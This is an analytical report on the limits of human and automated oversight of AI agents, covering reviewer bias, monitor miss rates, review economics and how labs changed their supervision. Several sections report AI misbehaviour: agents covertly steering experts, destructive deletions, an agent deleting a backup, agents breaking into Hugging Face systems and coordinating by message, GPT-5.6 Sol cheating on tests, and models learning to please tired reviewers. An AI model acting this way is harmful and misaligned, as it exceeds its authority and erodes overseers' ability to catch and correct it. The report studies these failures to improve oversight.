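The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in industrial automation in 1983. An operator whose plant runs itself gets little practice and loses track of what the plant is doing, but has to take over when something unusual happens. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this irony of automation to AI agents and argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities needed to oversee it.

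Research describes several separate effects that can weaken human review. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many prompts in a row. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect reviewers who are fully alert. Anchoring makes reviewers more likely to agree with an answer they saw before forming their own.

*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment on how far an agent can sway experts. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. They had to make four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly instructed each agent to argue for one option, picked at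 random, without misrepresenting the data.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option and in 6% when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments in their own explanations, and 15% credited the agent.

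These figures also suggest that it helps to form a view first. The agent's preference was random, so it should have matched an analyst's stated view about half the time. Analysts who had stated a view would then have chosen the agent's option in about 77% of cases, the average of 60% and 94%. The overall rate was 86%, so analysts who hadn't stated a view must have followed the agent more often than that. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's for this reason. However, the comparison isn't randomised, and analysts with a view of their own may have known more.

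Both options were always defensible, so the 86% is not an error rate. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* argues that following a sound argument does not mean giving up one's judgement. The agent also had less influence on the final recommendation, which depended more on the numbers. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. In the researchers' main statistical model, the effect on the overall recommendation was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069). UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* adds that the experiment covered only one task and that the researchers had set up the agents to push a position. The result is still awkward for anyone who relies on experts to notice when an agent is steering them, since 52% of those who answered a closing questionnaire thought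 the final recommendation reflected mainly their own judgement.

TecnoAndroid reports that Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome and two colleagues ran five experiments in which they gave 3,132 people hard questions along with deliberately false AI suggestions. Participants could always answer "I don't know", but far fewer did after seeing a suggestion. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. The participants were not specialists reviewing work in their own field, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a doctor or an engineer.

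Reviewers can also trust AI too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an older experiment in which radiologists received predictions from an AI tool that performed better than two-thirds of them. On average, the tool didn't improve their performance, partly because they often overrode it when it was confident. Telling them to be more sceptical would have made that worse. They needed to know when the tool was likely to be right, but current agents' own confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

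### Loss of skill

Reviewers take longer to regain a lost skill than to recover from fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on "deskilling" and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. They worry most about beginners, who may never learn the work well enough to check it.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that some worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and check code. One said that when results come so quickly and easily, it gets harder to take the time to really learn something. Respondents said they could fully delegate only up to 20% of their work, so most of it still involved them.

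This is weaker evidence than the experiments on approval and bias. People may overestimate or underestimate their own decline, and a change in brain activity during one task does not show that they have lost a skill. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same people without AI before and after months of working with agents, and compare them with colleagues who had not used agents.

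Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent asks someone to authorise an action in the middle of a plan already under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task. They also point to the essay-writing evidence and to a growing number of people who report trouble staying attentive, and argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They also warn that poor review can feed back into training. If a company treats approvals as a sign of good work, its models may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval from tired reviewers.

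The remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotating reviewers, and asking reviewers, before they approve something important, what evidence would change their minds. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. If a shop slips 50 wrong refunds into the queue in a month and the clerk stops ten, the shop knows that the catch rate is around 20%, which it could not learn by counting approvals. Mitchell and colleagues did not test these measures on people supervising agents, and they acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance.

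### Experts judging finished work

Review seems to work much better when experts judge finished work in their own field. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

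The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and confidence ratings of 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering without help, so the papers contained real experiments. The reviewers objected to the research itself, and found flaws that they would have missed by checking only that the code ran. The agents had chosen data and experiments without good reason, tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, and drawn conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

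Unlike a person clicking through prompts, these reviewers had spent months on the same question, could see the whole paper, had the job of saying yes or no, and spent days on the review. Ordinary peer review offers much less. Kirgis and colleagues point to trials in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Expertise in the general area is evidently not enough when a reviewer has only a few hours.

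The experiment can't give a catch rate because it included only two papers, both poor. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach. If Kirgis and colleagues had included good papers written by people and hidden who wrote each paper, they could have measured how often the reviewers reject sound work. The reviewers' clear verdicts and specific objections make bias an unlikely explanation for the rejections, but a less obviously flawed paper would be a harder test.

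### Reviewing a plan

People rejected 39% of plans and 3% of commands, which suggests that they engage with plans in a way that they don't with commands. A plan comes up once or twice in a task, is written in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than anyone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists plan approval as one way to reduce fatigue.

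Users may reject a plan without having caught an error, because they changed their mind or found the plan sensible but preferred another. Anthropic planted dangerous steps in prompts but not in plans, so the catch rate for plans is unknown. It could be quite low for a harmful detail in an otherwise good plan.

An agent may not follow a plan that a reviewer has approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do. In the study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed inside the folders they were allowed to use but did more than they were asked. Plan review therefore works best with a later check of whether the agent kept to the plan, and software can do part of that check.

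### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer checks the five-hundredth command as carefully as the first. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses such a reviewer, has stopped some serious mistakes inside Anthropic. In one case, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have wiped out training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. A programmer several hours into a session could easily have approved those actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan.

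Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the test. It missed 11% of the commands in the study with paid testers. In a pilot with Apollo Research, a British firm that tests AI systems for safety, it missed 12% of artificial attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Earlier, in March, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate then could have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

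*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. Yan reports that auto mode missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

A stricter check would catch more but also interrupt more. The March version of auto mode had two stages. The quick first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases but would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecked whatever the first had flagged, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Over 1,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would cause 85 interruptions, while the two stages together would cause four. If each interruption went to a person, using the first stage alone would bring back the fatigue that the classifier was meant to prevent.

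A second reviewer helps only if it catches what the first misses. Two checks that each miss 11% of dangerous commands would together miss about 1.2% if their misses were unrelated, but still 11% if they always missed the same ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught and only 5% of those it missed. Adding the testers as a second check would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110. Some commands were apparently hard for both, although the testers missed so many overall that they could not have added much.

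The overlap could be larger when one model reviews another of the same family. In March, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reviewed the work of Claude agents. If their shared training leads both to the same wrong judgment of what a user would accept, the classifier will approve the agent's mistake. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't persuade it to approve a bad action, but this doesn't help with mistakes that both models would make anyway.

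A model from another company may be less independent than it looks. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failings recurred. But this result concerns how well models do research, and judging research seems to be easier for them. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers over dozens of rounds, and none ended in acceptance. Those reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and keeping the same approach, since nothing in the set-up let an AI reviewer halt the project.

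## Which outputs need review, and how review limits scale

Experts who spend days on one paper catch faults that a person clicking through approval prompts would miss, but a shop can't spend even ten minutes on every refund. It has to choose which outputs a person checks based on how much harm an error could cause.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, c the catch rate, L the loss from an error that gets through and R the cost of one review. A review prevents an average loss of p × c × L, so it pays for itself when p × c × L > R, or:

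L > R / (p × c)

Suppose an agent gets 2% of its outputs wrong and each review costs $10, for ten minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, review is worth the money when an error would cost more than $625. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, an error would have to cost more than about $3,700.

In Yan's experiment, people spent about eight seconds on each approval prompt, rather than ten minutes. At the same wage, that costs 13 cents, so the check can be worth having even if it misses most errors. The last column of the table assumes that only one output in 10,000 is wrong, which may be closer to the truth for destructive commands.

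| Kind of review | Catch rate | Smallest loss that justifies it, 2% wrong | Same, 0.01% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight seconds ($0.13) | 13.6% | $49 | $9,800 |
| Ten minutes ($10) | 13.6% | $3,700 | $735,000 |
| Ten minutes ($10) | 80% | $625 | $125,000 |

When errors are rare, even a good reviewer has to read many outputs to find one. If one output in 10,000 contains an error, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has to read 12,500 outputs, on average, for each error they catch.

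The rule treats each review as separate, but reviewers have limited attention. If fatigue explains why Anthropic's testers missed more dangerous commands late in a session, each extra prompt makes their review of the others less useful. A second check is also less useful than the first. Testers blocked only six of the 1,053 commands that auto mode would have allowed. An eight-second glance after auto mode is therefore worthwhile only when the potential loss exceeds about $1,200, compared with $49 when nothing else checks the command.

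Under this rule, the refund agent's small payments aren't worth checking one by one. At a 2% error rate, even a perfect review of a $60 refund saves only $1.20 on average, enough to pay a clerk for 72 seconds. A corrupted policy page changes this because the agent repeats the same wrong refund until someone notices, and the losses add up. If the shop checks one refund in 100 at random against a reliable copy of the policy, and the clerk recognises 80% of the wrong ones, an average of 125 wrong refunds will go out before she finds one, at a cost of $7,500. Checking one in 20 reduces that to 25 refunds and $1,500.

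### Undo, forbid or review

The loss from an error also depends on whether anyone can reverse it. Suppose someone notices the error in time with probability d and can undo it at a cost of U. The expected loss from an error that gets through is then:

d × U + (1 − d) × L

If losing a database would cost $50,000, restoring a backup costs $500, and someone notices in time in 95% of cases, the expected loss falls to $2,975. By the first rule, a ten-minute review that catches 13.6% of errors would then no longer be worth its cost at a 2% error rate, but one that catches 80% still would. A backup also covers any number of agents, while the company has to pay a reviewer again for each deletion. But a backup only helps if the agent can't delete it, as the agent at PocketOS did.

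If an agent never needs an action, it is simpler to forbid the action than to review it. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block recursive deletes outright, which are commands that erase a folder and everything inside it. The block works the same way however many commands the agent issues, but it will sometimes stop a deletion that somebody wanted.

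Some actions are hard to undo but also hard to forbid. Nobody can recall an email that the recipient has read, but an agent that can't send messages is much less useful to some people. An engineer at Nuro and a manager at Garner Health both told Vorwerck that they keep control of messages to other people, even though they use auto mode for nearly everything else. At Gusto, another technology company, an engineer checks each action by hand when he works on live systems. He described weighing the time saved against the likely mistakes and how catastrophic they would be, which amounts to applying the expected-loss rule without numbers. Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, so they show which actions satisfied users choose to control themselves, but they aren't evidence that those choices are right.

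### Who requires review

The rule leads a company to review too little when someone else bears the loss. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may lose a year's salary while the company loses very little, so the company has little reason to pay for a review. Laws and usage policies require human oversight in many such cases.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Remote biometric identification,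 such as matching faces on a camera feed, is the only use for which Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

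The main developers already set conditions on human review for their customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, credit, insurance and law enforcement. They also require a licensed professional to be involved in tailored legal or medical advice. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 asks for a qualified professional to review output in fields such as law, health care and finance before it reaches a consumer. Google's policy on prohibited uses requires human supervision of automated decisions that could seriously harm a person's rights in high-risk areas.

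Anthropic's policy emphasises the reviewer's qualifications, while Article 14 emphasises what the reviewer can see and stop. None of the rules sets a minimum catch rate, so a company could appoint a trained person with full authority, give her 300 decisions a day and never learn how many bad ones she approves. Article 14 mentions automation bias but does not require anyone to measure it.

### The ceiling on speed

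Suppose an agent takes over a task that takes a person 60 minutes. A person spends 15 minutes reviewing each output and redoes one in five by hand because it is so poor. The average human time per task is then 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes, so a person can complete at most 60/27, or about 2.2, times as many tasks, even if the agent finishes instantly.

In general, if the task takes a person T minutes, the review takes r minutes and a share q of outputs must be redone by hand, the largest possible gain is:

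gain = T / (r + q × T)

| Review time for a 60-minute task | 5% redone | 20% redone | 50% redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15.0 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 minutes | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 15 minutes | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 30 minutes | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

If each review takes 30 minutes and half the outputs have to be redone, the agent saves no human time. If one output in five has to be redone, the agent can't reduce human time by more than a factor of five, even if review takes no time, so each further speedup in review helps less.

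The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole job can go.

Sending bad outputs back to the agent raises the ceiling. If each new attempt also has a one-in-five chance of rejection, an accepted output needs 1.25 reviews on average, which takes 18.75 minutes and allows a gain of 3.2. This works only if the agent doesn't keep failing on the same tasks, as the steady agent described earlier would. The calculation leaves out the time spent writing the request and counts errors the reviewer misses as successes. A company can always exceed the ceiling by reviewing less carefully, but the missed errors then cause problems later or for someone else.

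### How long agents run before a person steps in

The best survey of deployed agents, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), draws on interviews with 20 teams and practitioners' survey responses about 86 agents in regular use or in pilots. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest challenge. Even agents that served outside customers usually assisted an expert who made the final check.

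Some of the interviewed teams said their agents finished work ten times faster than people. They were comparing how long the work took to complete, while the ceiling of two or three concerns how much human time it uses, so both figures can be right. An agent that prepares an insurance request in minutes can save a patient days of waiting while saving the clinic much less labour.

Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks and stopped collecting data in November 2025, so they advise against reading their percentages as fixed rates. The short runs may also be due as much to simple tasks as to cautious supervision. Coding runs have since become much longer. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default, though this doesn't show how often the software should stop to ask.

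OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks in its research organisation that would take a person four to eight hours. A substantial minority succeeded without intervention. An automated classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company left out uncertain cases. The interventions may have included helpful hints as well as corrections of serious errors, so the figure does not show how many of these tasks would have failed without a person.

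By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a member of the research organisation worked. Researchers who did nothing but review would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. They also had to choose the research questions and judge the results, so the time left for review must have been much shorter. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, engineers also reported shifting towards managing AI systems.

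### More code and less review

At one software company, output grew faster than the supply of reviewers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

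| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. By these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three a month, and approved about twice as many without comment. The company reached its target partly by changing what counted as enough review.

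He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the old human review had not been catching serious errors, or the automated reviewers caught them instead. The researchers also can't rule out damage that takes longer to appear, since these measures miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain. Still, the flat reversal rate is some evidence against the view that human review is indispensable.

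Open-source projects also review AI-assisted work less often, although the cause is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had a human review, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused much of it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help were closed without an explicit review.

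Developers using AI tools have also increased their output of code much more than their output of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Developers who had adopted three generations of AI tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

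The economists explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. How well one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution, σ. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows. For one stage, if code X and human effort H both start at 1 and carry equal weight, the output is:

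output = (½ × X^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from (σ − 1)/σ. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, but the gain stays finite with any weights as long as σ is below 1 and the stage needs some human effort.

Review is only one of the human stages in this model. Developers also have to decide what to build and when to publish it, so the fall from 180% to 30% does not measure the effect of review alone. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the app stores they studied, but no rise in total use, which suggests that a shortage of interested customers may also matter. Their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use. Better models could also reduce the need for human work at the later stages.

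### Why copies of one model fail together

When a shop runs 1,000 copies of its refund agent, the copies share the same parameters, instructions and policy pages. A request or page that misleads one will therefore often mislead the others, so their errors won't reliably average out.

Suppose each of the 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten will fail on a typical day. If they always fail together, all 1,000 will fail on about one day in 100, and none will fail on the other days. The average is the same, but clerks who can handle ten bad refunds a day will be overwhelmed on the day all the agents fail.

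Real agents fall between these extremes. If N agents each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is:

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

For the shop's 1,000 agents, the standard deviation of the daily failure count is about 3 when ρ is zero and 32 when ρ is 0.1. A weak tendency to fail together therefore makes the daily count about ten times as variable.

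A thousand identical errors from a shared failure are easier to notice than ten unrelated ones, and one repair may fix them all. The shop can limit the damage much more by trying a new version on a few agents first, or by capping the total that all its agents can refund in an hour, than by adding clerks.

Agents can also influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the agents had exchanged messages, so they were not acting independently. The count alone does not prove that they influenced each other, because 1,200 independent agents, each 58% likely to attack, would have produced about the same number.

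Reid and colleagues warn that oversight of systems with many agents can reach its limit before people have time to intervene. Someone who reads one agent's record may see an ordinary exchange of messages and miss what the group is doing. If two organisations run the agents, neither may be able to see or stop all of them.

### How the laboratories changed their supervision

OpenAI first responded by restricting what its agents could do. OpenAI says that on 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, tested its research environments against attack and extended its automated monitoring. The company now asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, when it can still correct faults before customers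 use the model.

On 7 August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but increased use by other models made up about 85% of the difference. Restricting one model can therefore shift work to other models without slowing the organisation much. Whether this reduces the risk depends on how dangerous the other models are.

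Anthropic has also described relying on automatic checks, though it did not present them as a response to the Hugging Face incident. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

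If each of those 50 cases took two hours, three people could handle them. Human review on this scale takes little staff time because almost nothing reaches a human, and its value depends on whether the software picks the right 50 cases. Mint gives no catch rate for either system, and the low blocking rate can't substitute for one. Outsiders may soon be able to find out more, since Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'.

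### Work that is cheap to check

Agents can work much faster when a program can do most of the checking. In 2026, a single engineer supervised agents that ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, in 11 days. A port rewrites a program without changing what it is supposed to do, so the same tests can run on both versions, and any difference in the results probably indicates an error. The agents can fix the error and rerun the tests, leaving the engineer to review only what they can't resolve.

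In the formula, this reduces both the review time and the share of outputs that a person must redo. If a 60-minute task needs one minute of human attention and the agent repairs its own failures, the gain could reach 60-fold. But passing the tests does not show that the new code is secure or easy to maintain. A port also requires far fewer decisions about what the program should do than a new product does.

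Research can also be easy to check if it has a clear score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem where success meant closing a measurable gap in performance. They closed 97% of the gap in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents had to choose for themselves which data and tests would answer a research question, and expert reviewers rejected both papers.

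At Nuro, agents run overnight on tasks with a clear measure of success, such as reducing a program's memory use. Vorwerck reports that one worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left an engineer three pull requests to read in the morning. The engineer did not have to approve each step, but still had to decide whether to keep the changes.

How easily people can check the output may partly explain where companies use agents. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's public service for developers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Programmers also built these agents and used them first, so their lead may shrink as people in other fields learn to delegate.

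An automatic check is only as good as what it measures, and an agent that works all night to raise a score has many chances to cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in METR's tests. A person may therefore need to review the check more carefully than any single output. In the refund shop, a program can confirm that the payment matches the price of the kettle, but it can't tell from the price whether the kettle in the customer's photograph arrived cracked or cracked when the customer dropped it.
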